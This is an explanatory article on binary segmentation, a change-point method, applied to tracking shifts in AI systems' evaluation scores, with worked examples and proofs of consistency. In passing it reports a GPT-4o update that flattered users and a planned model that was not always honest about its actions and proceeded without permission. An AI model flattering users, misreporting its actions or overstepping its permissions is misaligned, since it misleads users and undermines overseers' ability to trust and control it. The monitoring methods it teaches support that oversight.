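# Binary segmentation for detecting shifts in an AI system's behaviour across evaluation batches, and how far its consistency guarantees carry over

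## The monitoring problem and the change-point model

Binary segmentation is a statistical method for finding when a sequence of measurements shifts from one level to another. It finds the best place to cut the sequence in two, checks whether the two parts differ by more than chance would produce, and, if they do, repeats the search inside each part. The method belongs to change-point analysis, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s and is used in genomics, climatology, finance and cyber-security. Under certain conditions the method is *consistent*, meaning that as the sequence grows longer, the probability that it finds the right number of changes, each close to its true position, tends to one.

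Developers, customers and outside auditors of AI systems collect sequences of this kind by running a system on a set of test cases every day and recording the share it passes. An *item* is one scored test case or one logged interaction with a user. A *batch* is the set of items scored at one time, and its score is a summary such as the pass rate. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public example, a tracker that runs Anthropic's coding agent on 50 software-engineering tasks a day. The score can also measure something other than accuracy. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists calibration, refusals, human corrections and error rates within subgroups of users as things to track, and states the operational question as "Has the system's behavior changed?"

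Some streams come from a *fixed suite*, a set of test items rerun in every batch. Others come from a *deployment log*, a record of real use in which the inputs vary from day to day. The difference affects how a change in score can be explained.

### Why scores shift

The most obvious cause of a shift is a new model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it was clearly more sycophantic than the one before. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company adjusted the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. A daily sycophancy score would probably have jumped after the update and dropped back about four days later.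 OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so its release process produced no score in which a change-point method could have detected the shift.

A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. An average over all of these behaviours could have stayed level while some improved and others got worse, which is a reason to keep a separate stream for each behaviour that matters.

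Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and changes of prompt can shift scores just as far. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical assistant that recommends urgent care in 85% of the cases that call for it. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises the figure to 90%. A prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%.

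Faults in the infrastructure that serves a model can lower the quality of its responses even when the model itself hasn't changed. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. Changes to the product built around a model can also lower quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes, made to Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026.

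Changes in the measuring equipment can also shift scores. A *harness* is the software that presents test items to a model and collects its answers, and a *grader* is whatever marks them, often another model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that two harness settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that enabled compaction of its context, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. The model was the same in both runs. A team that switched harness halfway through a record would see a large jump and could easily attribute it to the model. Similarly, a stricter grader can lower scores even if the model hasn't changed.

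In a deployment log, the users can change too. Xie mentions shifting prompts, new user populations, altered document collections and adversarial use. A fixed suite rules out most of these changes because its questions stay the same, but it covers only the questions somebody chose to include.

A change-point method responds to all of these causes alike. It uses only the scores, so it can return a date but not a cause, and people then have to find out what happened around that date.

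### The piecewise-constant model

The standard mathematical description is simple. Let T be the number of batches in the record and Xₜ the score of batch t. Then

Xₜ = μₜ + εₜ,  t = 1, …, T,

where μₜ is the underlying mean score and εₜ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean is *piecewise constant*: it stays at one value for a stretch of batches, jumps to another, and stays there until the next jump. Each jump marks a *change point*. Cho and Kirch (2021), in *Data segmentation algorithms*, a survey of the field, treat this as the canonical change-point problem. They observe that analysts can reduce many other problems to it by transforming the data first. To look for a change in the variability of answer lengths, for instance, one can track the squared deviations from the usual length and search for a shift in their mean.

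Two further quantities describe how hard the changes are to find. The *jump size* κ is the smallest difference in mean score across any change point. The *spacing* δ is the smallest number of batches between neighbouring change points, counting the start and end of the record as change points. The ends are included because a change three batches before the end leaves only three batches of evidence about the new level, however long the old level lasted.

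One example will serve throughout. A team runs 200 test items a day for 120 days on a system whose true pass rate is 0.80. If the items are independent, the number of passes in a batch follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads would in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A single item has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging m independent items divides the variance by m, so

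σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = √0.0008 ≈ 0.0283.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of batches | 120 |
| m | items per batch | 200 |
| σ | batch noise: standard deviation of a batch score while behaviour is unchanged | 0.0283 |
| κ | jump size | 0.05, if the pass rate falls to 0.75 |
| δ | spacing | 40, if that fall comes after batch 80 and is the only change |

If nothing is wrong, the daily score will lie between about 0.745 and 0.855 on 95 days out of 100. A real fall from 0.80 to 0.75 moves the mean by 1.8σ, so the first bad day will often look like an ordinary one. Smaller batches make a shift harder to detect. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that, for the tracker with 50 tasks a day, a single day's result must move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 2.3 points when 1,400 results are pooled.

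Pooling is the reason to model the whole record instead of comparing each batch with the one before. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a difference between successive versions of a model that exceeds a chosen threshold, 10 percentage points in their medical example. That is reasonable for a handful of versions, each measured with many items. Carried over to daily batches of 200, it works badly. The difference between two neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0283 = 0.04, so a perfectly stable system would cross the 10-point line once or twice in 120 days, while a lasting fall of 3 points would usually go unnoticed. Yet if that fall came at the midpoint, the averages of the 60 batches before it and the 60 after it would differ by nearly six standard errors. Cho and Kirch make the same point in general terms: looking for outliers among successive differences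 is no adequate substitute for change-point detection. (Ciaperoni and colleagues themselves suggest change-point methods for picking out candidate dates.)

It also follows that one very bad day is an outlier and hardly a change point, because the theory concerns levels that last. Evidence about a small jump grows as the new level continues, but a one-day failure provides only one batch of evidence, however long the team keeps collecting data.

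The model is an idealisation, since behaviour may change gradually instead of jumping, and noise may carry over from one day to the next. Xie argues that interactions with deployed language models are dependent and adaptive, so the more relevant change may be in how scores behave given past scores. Cho and Kirch defend the piecewise model modestly, as one of the simplest departures from a stable process and a reasonable one in many applications. It is a natural starting point for a system that changes when someone releases a new version.

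### Whether, when, and just now

A team with 120 scores might only want to know whether anything changed. In the notation above, this means testing the hypothesis that there are no change points against the alternative that there is at least one. The team can correctly conclude that something changed even if its estimate of the date is poor.

Estimating how many changes happened, and when, requires more from the data. Statisticians call this task data segmentation, and the consistency theorems for binary segmentation apply to it. An auditor reconstructing an incident needs the dates of the changes to determine which releases to inspect and which users were affected.

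The team on duty, however, usually wants to know whether the system has changed in the last few days. A *false alarm* is a change declared when none occurred, and the *detection delay* is the number of batches between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms less frequent but lengthens the detection delay.

These needs correspond to two branches of the subject. *Offline* analysis is applied retrospectively to a complete record. *Online* analysis produces a decision after every batch, using only the scores so far. Xie writes the online rule as an alarm time, the first batch t at which some detection statistic, computed from scores 1 to t, exceeds a limit b. The analyst sets b so that false alarms are acceptably rare while the system is in its normal state.

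Statisticians developed binary segmentation for offline analysis, and Cho and Kirch discuss it in that setting, leaving online methods out of their survey. An offline analyst has more data from after the change. Suppose the pass rate in the example falls to 0.75 after batch 80. An analyst looking back from batch 120 has 40 batches at the new level. On the morning after the fall, the team has only one, with a pass rate on average 1.8σ below the old mean. After four days, roughly as long as the sycophantic GPT-4o was in service, the average of the new batches is about 3.5 standard errors below the old level, which is strong evidence of a change if one already suspects that date.

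A team can run an offline method every morning on the data collected so far, but this turns it into an online procedure. An error rate that was correct for a single analysis of a complete record is no longer the chance of a false alarm over months of daily analyses.

### When the date is already known

Often a release log gives the date of an update, so the team knows when something might have changed and doesn't need to search for it. It can average the scores before the update, average those after it, and divide the difference by its standard error. With *a* batches before the update and *b* after, the standard error is σ√(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If nothing changed, the ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

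A search over all dates needs a higher limit. The 120 batches can be cut in 119 places, each cut gives a ratio of this kind, and binary segmentation uses the largest. With a limit of 1.96, a stable record would produce about six significant cuts on average, and more than half of all stable records would contain at least one. In this example, the limit has to rise to about 3.1 to keep the chance of any false declaration at 5%. The usual Bonferroni correction, which treats the 119 cuts as separate tests and divides the 5% among them, would give 3.5. That is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring cuts share almost all their data and their ratios rise and fall together.

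For an update at the midpoint of the record, the standard error is about 0.0052. An observed change of 1.0 percentage point is then significant if the date of the change is known, but 1.6 points are needed when the date has to be searched for. If only 10 batches have come in since the update, the thresholds are 1.8 and 2.9 points.

The lower threshold is valid only when the date comes from a source other than the scores. Someone who spots an apparent dip on a chart and tests that date at 1.96 has already searched the scores by eye. Testing several logged dates calls for a modest correction. With five dates, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.58, still well below 3.1. When a rollout takes more than a day, as the GPT-4o update did, it is sensible to leave the transitional batches out of both averages. A significant result also does little to identify the cause if a new grader went live on the same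 day.

Logs are incomplete, especially for people outside the company. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail about the changes. A serving bug may not appear in any log until an engineer finds it. In such cases the date of the change is unknown, and the analyst has to search for it, which is harder than testing for a change at a known date.

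## How binary segmentation works

Binary segmentation takes the before-and-after comparison that a team would make for a known date and applies it to every possible date.

### The split statistic

Take the batches numbered s to e and consider a split after batch b. Let n₁ = b − s + 1 be the number of batches up to the split and n₂ = e − b the number after it, with mean scores X̄₁ and X̄₂. The *split statistic* is

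C(b) = √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ) × |X̄₁ − X̄₂|.

Statisticians call it the CUSUM statistic. (Page's CUSUM chart, an online procedure, is a different thing with a similar name.)

The square root cancels the factor √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) in the standard error of the difference, so the scaled difference has a standard deviation of σ wherever the split falls. In a record of 120 batches, the unscaled difference has a standard deviation of 0.0284 for a split after batch 1 but only 0.0052 for a split after batch 60. A search for the largest unscaled difference would therefore often pick a split among the first or last few batches.

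Scaling only partly removes the tendency for false detections to fall near the two ends. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, simulated data with no change and found that false detections still cluster there, because the statistics at neighbouring splits are less strongly correlated near the ends than in the middle. A team willing to assume that every level lasts at least, say, five batches can exclude the outermost splits from the search and use a slightly lower threshold.

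Maximising C(b) is the same as fitting the best one-step function by least squares. Suppose an analyst first fits a single flat line to the scores, at their overall mean X̄, and then two flat lines, at X̄₁ up to batch b and at X̄₂ after it. The second fit reduces the sum of squared errors by

n₁(X̄₁ − X̄)² + n₂(X̄₂ − X̄)².

Since X̄ is the weighted average of X̄₁ and X̄₂, this simplifies to n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (X̄₁ − X̄₂)², which is C(b)². The error of the single line is the same for every b, so the split with the largest C(b) leaves the smallest error. Fryzlewicz (2014) points out in *Wild Binary Segmentation for Multiple Change-Point Detection* that if there is only one change and the noise is independent and normal, this split is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change's date.

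### The recursion

*Finite Sample Complexity Analysis of Binary Segmentation* (Hocking, 2024) credits the algorithm to Scott and Knott, who published it in 1974 as a way of sorting group means into clusters. Vostrikova applied it to random processes in 1981 and was probably the first to propose doing so, according to Fryzlewicz. She also proved that it was consistent when the number of changes is fixed. Regression trees in machine learning grow by the same kind of repeated splitting.

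In pseudocode, with ζ for the threshold:

```
BinSeg(s, e, ζ):
    if s = e: stop
    compute C(b) for every b from s to e − 1
    let b* be the split with the largest C(b)
    if C(b*) > ζ:
        record a change after batch b*
        BinSeg(s, b*, ζ)
        BinSeg(b* + 1, e, ζ)
```

The analyst starts the algorithm by calling BinSeg(1, T, ζ). Each call looks for only one change, and the algorithm never revises an earlier split. Because it is *greedy* in this sense, its first two splits may fit the data less well than the best possible pair.

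Binary segmentation can look for a single change in a stretch that contains several because, without noise, the split statistic always reaches its maximum at one of the true changes, as Venkatraman proved in 1992. Noise can still move the maximum elsewhere when changes cancel each other in the long averages (masking). The result also depends on the kind of change. Fryzlewicz (2026), in *LABS*, gives the example of a signal that rises until time 200, stays flat until time 400 and then falls until time 600. The corresponding statistic for changes in slope peaks near time 300, in the middle of the flat part, so binary segmentation would begin by reporting a change where there is none.

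### A worked example

Suppose the pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.74 after batch 60 and stays there. Leaving noise aside for a moment, the split after batch 60 gives

C(60) = √(60 × 60 / 120) × 0.06 = √30 × 0.06 ≈ 0.329,

which is 11.6σ. A common threshold is σ√(2 log T), with the natural logarithm. For T = 120 it comes to 3.09σ, almost the same as the 5% limit of 3.1 for a single search. Other splits give smaller values:

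| Split after batch | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(b) without noise, in units of σ | 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

Most of the wrong splits also exceed the threshold, which is why the algorithm records only the largest and then searches again.

Real scores add noise with a standard deviation of 1σ to each of these values, far too little to hide the peak. The algorithm records a change at batch 60 or very close to it, then searches batches 1 to 60 and batches 61 to 120 separately. Neither half contains a change, so the statistics there are only noise, and the largest is typically about 2σ. This is below the threshold of 3.09σ, so both searches stop and the algorithm reports one change. Noise has about a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold in each half, so the algorithm would report a false second change in about 8% of such records.

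If the pass rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, the peak is √30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.110, or 3.9σ, which is only 0.8σ above the threshold of 3.09σ. In about one record in five, noise will push the statistic at batch 60 below the threshold, and in those records the algorithm will often miss the change. The estimated date of the change is also less certain. Without noise, the statistic at batch 50 is 3.3σ, close enough to the peak that noise will make it higher than the statistic at batch 60 in about one record in seven. With the six-point fall, this would happen in fewer than one record in a thousand.

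An example with two changes shows the recursion. Suppose the pass rate is 0.80 up to batch 60, 0.74 from then up to batch 90, and 0.70 after that. On the whole record, the statistic is 15.5σ at batch 60 and 13.4σ at batch 90, so the algorithm splits at batch 60 first. In the right half, comparing the 30 batches at 0.74 with the 30 at 0.70 gives a statistic of 5.5σ, and the algorithm records the second change at batch 90.

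### Estimating the noise

These calculations assume that σ is known. In practice the analyst usually has to estimate it, and the obvious estimate, the standard deviation of all 120 scores, is too large if there has been a change, because it includes the variation caused by the change as well as the noise. With the six-point fall, the estimate would be about 0.041 instead of 0.028.

The usual remedy is to work with the differences between successive scores, Dₜ = Xₜ₊₁ − Xₜ. If the scores are independent, each difference has mean zero and variance 2σ², except where a change falls between the two batches. A single change affects only one of the 119 differences, and an estimate based on medians will hardly notice it:

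σ̂ = (1.483 / √2) × median of |Dₜ − median(D)|.

The factor 1.483 converts a median absolute deviation into a standard deviation for normal data. Dividing by √2 is needed because each difference contains the noise of two batches.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, show how this estimate can fail. They simulated series of 300 points with two changes and segmented them by penalised least squares, which also needs an estimate of σ. With normal noise, they found the right number of changes in 99 of 100 series. With Laplace noise, which has the same variance but more extreme values, they did so in only 29 and reported close to five changes on average. Much of the error came from underestimating σ, and using the true value raised the count to 63. They did equally well by subtracting a moving median from the data and estimating the noise from what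 was left. The median's window must be shorter than the shortest segment, whose length the analyst has to guess.

Positive correlation between successive batches also makes σ̂ too small, because neighbouring scores then differ less than independent scores would. For a pass rate, the binomial formula provides a check on σ̂. It gives 0.0283 in the example, and if σ̂ is far from that, the items or the batches are probably not independent.

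### Choosing how many changes to report

Thresholds usually take the form σ√(C₀ log T), where the analyst chooses the constant C₀. The calculation above used C₀ = 2. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz derive an upper value of 6 from a Bonferroni correction over every possible segment and every split inside it. They consider this too strict in practice because the statistics for those segments and splits overlap heavily. They suggest looking for a value between 2 and 6, and describe a good universal choice as "still an open question".

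| C₀ | Threshold for T = 120 | Fall at the midpoint that just reaches it, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.09σ | 1.6 points |
| 3.38 | 4.02σ | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 5.36σ | 2.8 points |

The two-point fall passes the threshold at the lowest of these values but on average fails to at the other two, so the choice matters for changes that a team might care about. Fryzlewicz simulated many signals of 100 to 2,000 points and found that values close to C₀ = 2 gave the smallest error in the number of changes. In their later chapter, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz conclude that 2 tends to report too many changes and 3.38 too few. Both findings are for *wild* binary segmentation, a variant that also searches many shorter intervals and so has more opportunities for a false alarm. Plain binary segmentation on 120 batches is less prone to false alarms, and C₀ = 2 is a defensible starting point for a single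 analysis of a complete record. The consistency theorems place further requirements on the threshold, and a team that reruns the analysis every morning needs a different one.

The analyst can instead set the threshold by simulation: generate several thousand stable records of the same length, find the largest split statistic in each, and take the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz often find this the simplest approach, and it extends easily to a minimum segment length or to noise that isn't normal.

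Choosing a threshold amounts to choosing the number of changes, as *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (2026) observes, so the analyst can also choose that number directly. To do this, one runs the algorithm with ζ = 0, so that it keeps splitting until nothing is left to split, and sorts the splits from the largest statistic to the smallest. The first k splits on the list form the candidate model with k changes. An *information criterion* then weighs the fit of each model against its complexity. The most common one, the Schwarz criterion, selects the k that minimises

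(T/2) × log(RSSₖ / T) + k log T,

where RSSₖ is the sum of squared errors left after k splits. The analyst sets an upper limit on k in advance.

In the example with the six-point fall, the first split lowers the first term by about 46 and adds a penalty of only log 120 ≈ 4.8, so the criterion accepts it. A second split with a statistic of 2σ lowers the first term by only about 2, less than the penalty, so the criterion selects one change. In general, a further split lowers the first term by roughly C(b)²/(2σ²), which exceeds log T when C(b) is greater than σ√(2 log T). The Schwarz criterion is therefore close to the threshold with C₀ = 2. Unlike the threshold, it doesn't require a separate estimate of σ.

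Lighter penalties risk detecting changes in stable records. The Akaike criterion, which many statistical packages report alongside the Schwarz criterion, adds a penalty of 2 per change regardless of the record's length. This corresponds to a threshold of only 2σ, which roughly half of all stable records of 120 batches would exceed.

### Running time

Computing each split statistic from scratch requires averaging all the scores on each side of the split. Storing the cumulative sums of the scores avoids this, because the sum over any stretch is then the difference of two stored numbers. Searching a segment therefore takes time proportional to its length.

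The total running time depends on where the splits fall. If each split is near the middle of its segment, every round of splitting passes over the full record once, and about log₂ T rounds reduce it to single batches. The running time is then proportional to T log T, which is typical. If each split instead cuts a single batch off one end, each search is almost as long as the one before.

Hocking counted exactly how many candidate splits the algorithm considers. For K splits of N data points, the number grows like N log K in the best case and NK in the worst. Splitting 64 points completely means considering 321 candidates in the best case and 2,016 in the worst. Hocking ran the algorithm on more than 16,000 genomic data sets, the largest with 263,169 points, and the counts stayed close to the best case.

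Speed is not a concern for a single evaluation stream. The worked example requires checking 237 candidate splits, 119 in the first search and 59 in each half. Speed starts to matter when a company monitors thousands of streams or simulates thousands of stable records to set each stream's threshold.

### Testing a change that the search has found

An ordinary t-test on the scores before and after a reported change overstates the evidence for that change, because the date was chosen using the same scores. The same problem arises with a dip picked out by eye. With a threshold of 3.09σ, the algorithm reports a split only if an ordinary test on the same two stretches, with σ known, would give a p-value of about 0.002 or less. Every reported change therefore passes that test easily, even if it is false.

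The estimated size of the change is biased for the same reason. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 100 points with a change of half a standard deviation in the middle, which their test detected about half the time. When it did, the estimated change was on average 62% too large. With the batch noise of the running example, a real fall of 1.4 points would be reported on average as 2.3. With 400 points, or with a change twice as large, the estimate was only 6% to 7% too large.

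In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2021) correct the p-value to account for the search. Their test uses only data sets in which the algorithm would have reported a change at the same place, and calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise among them if the mean had not changed there.

The test compares the average of a fixed number of points before the estimated change with the average of the same number after it. It then considers every value this difference could take if the scores on one side were raised and those on the other lowered, with everything else in the data unchanged. For each value, it checks whether binary segmentation would still report the change. The p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to the values for which it would. An ordinary test uses the whole distribution, including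 differences so small that the change would not have been reported or tested. In one illustration, the observed difference was −1, and the algorithm would have reported the same change for any difference of at least 0.2 in either direction.

As a simplified example, suppose the algorithm reports a change at batch 60 with a statistic of 3.9σ, the expected value for the two-point fall. An ordinary test gives p ≈ 0.0001. But among stable records whose statistic at batch 60 exceeds the 3.09σ threshold, about 5% also exceed 3.9σ, so a p-value that corrects only for the threshold is about 0.05. For the six-point fall, with a statistic of 11.6σ, the corrected p-value is still practically zero.

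If the team only wants to know whether anything changed in the record, it can skip the conditional test and compare 3.9σ with the largest statistics from simulated stable records, which gives p ≈ 0.004. The conditional test is useful when the algorithm has reported several changes and each one needs its own p-value.

Jewell and colleagues checked their method on simulated series of 2,000 points with no changes, forcing binary segmentation to report 50 changes. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values, while the conditional test kept its error rate at the intended level. An earlier exact test, by Hyun and colleagues in *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018), is also valid but has less power because it holds more of the algorithm's output fixed (the order and direction of all the changes as well as their locations). On a stretch of human DNA where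 binary segmentation reported 38 changes, a test of the earlier kind found 15 significant at the 5% level, and the two newer versions found 26 and 25. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) extends the idea of holding less fixed.

The conditional test assumes independent, normal noise with a constant σ, and its basic form also assumes that the analyst fixed the number of splits in advance. A team with a fixed suite can often use a simpler method if it can still run both the old and new versions of the system. It can collect fresh results from each and compare them with an ordinary test, which is valid because the new data was not used to choose the date.

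## What the consistency theorems prove

The algorithm found the right changes in the worked examples, but each example was a single record with convenient numbers. A consistency theorem gives the conditions under which the algorithm is consistent for a whole class of records.

Consistency requires each estimated change to be close to its true position, but statisticians define "close" differently. Cho and Kirch require the localisation error to become small relative to the length of the record. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2020), in *Univariate mean change point detection*, use a stricter definition, requiring the error to become small relative to the spacing δ. An error of 20 batches is about 5% of a 365-batch record, but half of a level that lasted only 40 batches. An auditor trying to match changes to releases would need the stricter definition.

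### From a fixed number of changes to a growing number

Vostrikova's 1981 theorem covers a fixed number of changes. According to Fryzlewicz, it allows several measurements at each time and gives rates at which the estimated positions of the changes approach the true ones, under technical conditions on the cumulative sums of the data. Her stopping rule was hard to use in practice because the test applied to each segment of the data depended on the positions of the earlier splits, which are random.

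Others later proved related results, apparently without knowing of her work or without connecting theirs to it. Bai's 1997 result covers a fixed number of changes and a form of correlated noise. In 2011 Chen, Cohen and Sackrowitz proved that the algorithm finds the right number of changes when that number is fixed and the noise is independent and normal.

Venkatraman (1992) allowed the number of changes to grow with T. This better fits a team that monitors a system for years, since a longer record usually includes more updates. The theorem requires every jump to exceed some fixed size, and its bounds on the localisation error are looser than later ones. Looser bounds matter in practice because the localisation error also determines which thresholds a theorem can allow.

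### Fryzlewicz's theorem

Theorem 3.1 in Fryzlewicz's 2014 paper tightened those bounds and let the jumps shrink as the record grows. The theorem sets σ = 1, so κ in the formulas below is the jump size in units of σ. In the running example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 gives κ = 2.12. C, C₁, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants whose values the theorem doesn't give, and C may take a different value each time it appears.

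| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | εₜ independent and normal, with variance 1 | Batches do not affect one another, and the batch noise is constant and known |
| Means | μₜ bounded | The mean score stays within fixed limits, as a pass rate always does |
| Spacing | δ ≥ C·T^Θ, with Θ ≤ 1 | Every level lasts for a number of batches that grows as a power of T |
| Jump size | κ ≥ C·T^(−ϖ), with ϖ ≥ 0 | Jumps may become smaller as the record grows, up to a certain rate |
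| Spacing and jump size together | Θ − ϖ/2 > 3/4 | Smaller jumps require longer levels |
| Threshold if Θ < 1 | ζ = c₁T^θ, with 1 − Θ < θ < Θ − 1/2 − ϖ | The threshold grows as a power of T, and the power must lie within a certain range |
| Threshold if Θ = 1 | c₂(log T)^p ≤ ζ ≤ c₃T^θ, with p > 1/2 and θ < 1/2 − ϖ | The threshold grows faster than √(log T) but more slowly than the statistic at a real change |

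Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − C₁/T, the algorithm reports the right number of changes and places each one within

C × (T/δ)² × log T / κ²

batches of its true position.

If the jumps have a fixed size, then ϖ = 0 and the spacing must grow faster than T^(3/4). If instead every level lasts for a fixed fraction of the record, then Θ = 1 and the jumps may shrink, but must do so more slowly than 1/√T. The standard error of the difference between two halves of the record shrinks as 1/√T, so a jump that shrank at the same rate would not stand out more clearly as the record grew.

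The limit also requires T to grow because the team tests more items, not because it splits the same items into smaller batches. If a team cut each daily batch of 200 items into four batches of 50, it would have 480 batches instead of 120. But σ would double from 0.028 to 0.057, and every jump would be half as large in units of σ. Cutting the batches ever more finely makes κ shrink exactly as 1/√T, which the theorem excludes.

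The bound on the localisation error grows with T/δ, roughly the number of levels of the minimum length that would fit into the record. For a single six-point fall at the midpoint of 120 batches, T/δ is 2 and κ² is 4.5. With C = 1, the bound is about four batches.

A second pass can reduce these errors when the levels are short compared with the record. Fryzlewicz suggests searching for each change again between the midpoints of the two estimated levels on either side of it. If the algorithm has reported changes at batches 60 and 90 of 120, the analyst would search again for the earlier one between batches 30 and 75 and for the later one between 75 and 105. Each search then covers a stretch with only one change. The second pass improves the estimated positions but doesn't relax the condition on spacing, because the first pass still has to find the changes.

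### How the proof works

Fryzlewicz describes the algorithm's behaviour in the proof as "deterministic on a random set whose probability approaches one". The proof first shows that the noise is almost always small everywhere at once. It then shows that the algorithm always succeeds when the noise is that small and T is large enough.

*The noise is small on every segment.* There are fewer than T³ ways to choose a start, a split and an end. For each choice, the noise adds a normal variable with standard deviation 1 to the difference in means before the absolute value is taken. The probability that this variable exceeds √(8 log T) in size is less than 1/T⁴, and fewer than T³ such probabilities add up to less than 1/T. So with probability at least 1 − 1/T, noise shifts every split statistic the algorithm could compute by at most √(8 log T), which is 6.2σ for T = 120. The bound is crude, but it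 holds for all segments simultaneously, so it still applies even though earlier noisy splits determine which segments the algorithm searches next.

*Venkatraman showed that, without noise, the statistic peaks at a true change.* Between two neighbouring changes, the noise-free statistic either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so its highest point cannot lie between them. The proof also requires the peak to be high. A change alone in its segment would give a statistic of at least the order κ√δ, but several changes in one segment can partly cancel, and the proof then guarantees only a peak of the order κδ/√T.

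*The split lands near a true change.* Noise can raise the statistic at one split by √(8 log T) and lower it at another by the same amount, so the algorithm may choose a split whose noise-free statistic is up to 2√(8 log T) below the peak. The proof takes the noise-free statistic to fall away from its peak at a rate at least of the order κ/√T per batch, so the chosen split lies within about √(T log T)/κ batches of a true change. Comparing the squared errors of two fitted step functions then reduces this distance to (T/δ)² log T/κ².

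*Later splits still work.* If a split falls r batches away from the true change, one of the two new segments begins or ends with r batches from the wrong level. The conditions of the theorem make r much smaller than δ, so any change still to be found remains far from the ends of its segment, and the same argument applies to the next search.

*The algorithm stops.* Once it has found every change, the remaining segments contain at most short strips of r batches at a wrong level. A strip of this kind adds at most about κ√r to the split statistic, which works out as (T/δ)√(log T). The threshold has to be higher than this, or the algorithm might report the strip as a change. It also has to be lower than κδ/√T, or the algorithm might stop before finding a real change. Leaving out constants, the requirement is

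(T/δ) × √(log T) < ζ < κδ/√T.

For a fixed jump size, a threshold can fit between these limits only if δ² exceeds T^(3/2) × √(log T). Ignoring the logarithm, the spacing δ must exceed T^(3/4), which is where the theorem's 3/4 comes from.

### The step that failed

The assumption about steepness is wrong when a segment contains several changes. It appeared as Lemma 2 of *Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2013), which extends binary segmentation to many series at once. To calculate how much the statistic drops at splits away from a true change, the proof used a formula that relates the statistic's value at any other split to its value at the change. The formula is correct only if the segment contains no other change. Fryzlewicz's 2014 proof relied on a similar bound from Lemma 2 of a 2012 paper by Cho and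 Fryzlewicz.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. If the pass rate falls once, from 0.80 to 0.74 after batch 60, the noise-free statistic is 11.6σ at batch 60 and 10.7σ at batch 55, a drop of 0.9σ over five batches. If the same fall happens in two steps, to 0.77 after batch 55 and to 0.74 after batch 65, the statistic is 10.69σ at each change and 10.65σ at batch 60, halfway between them. The drop over five batches is then only 0.04σ, so a tiny amount of noise could place the first split anywhere between the two changes.

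Cho and Fryzlewicz (2015), in *Corrections on "Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series"*, replaced the lemma with a weaker one, which they proved by following an argument of Venkatraman's that allows for several changes. Over a distance of r batches, the guaranteed fall is now of the order rδ/T² times the height of the peak. Since the peak may be as low as κδ/√T, the guaranteed fall per batch is now (δ/T)² times what it was. They recovered part of this loss by bounding the noise terms more carefully, but the factor (T/δ)² in the localisation error still became (T/δ)⁵.

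A larger localisation error leaves longer strips at the wrong level, and these require a higher threshold. Going through the stopping argument again with the new error gives

(T/δ)^(5/2) × √(log T) < ζ < κδ/√T.

For a fixed jump size, this allows a threshold only if δ^(7/2) exceeds T³ × √(log T), so the spacing δ must exceed about T^(6/7) instead of T^(3/4).

The correction note refers only to the 2013 paper. It was Cho and Kirch who applied it to the 2014 theorem: the comparison table in their survey cites the note and lists weaker rates for Fryzlewicz's version of binary segmentation. There, κ²δ has to exceed the order of

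T³ × δ^(−5/2) × log T.

Multiplying both sides by δ^(5/2) gives κ²δ^(7/2) > T³ log T. Solving for the spacing gives

δ > T^(6/7) × (log T / κ²)^(2/7),

which for a fixed jump size is again T^(6/7), apart from the logarithm.

| | Theorem of 2014 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing needed for a jump of fixed size | above T^(3/4) | above T^(6/7) |
| Localisation error, with κ in units of σ | (T/δ)² × log T / κ² | (T/δ)⁵ × log T / κ² |
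| Power θ in the threshold, for a fixed jump and δ = T^Θ with Θ < 1 | between 1 − Θ and Θ − 1/2 | between 5(1 − Θ)/2 and Θ − 1/2 |
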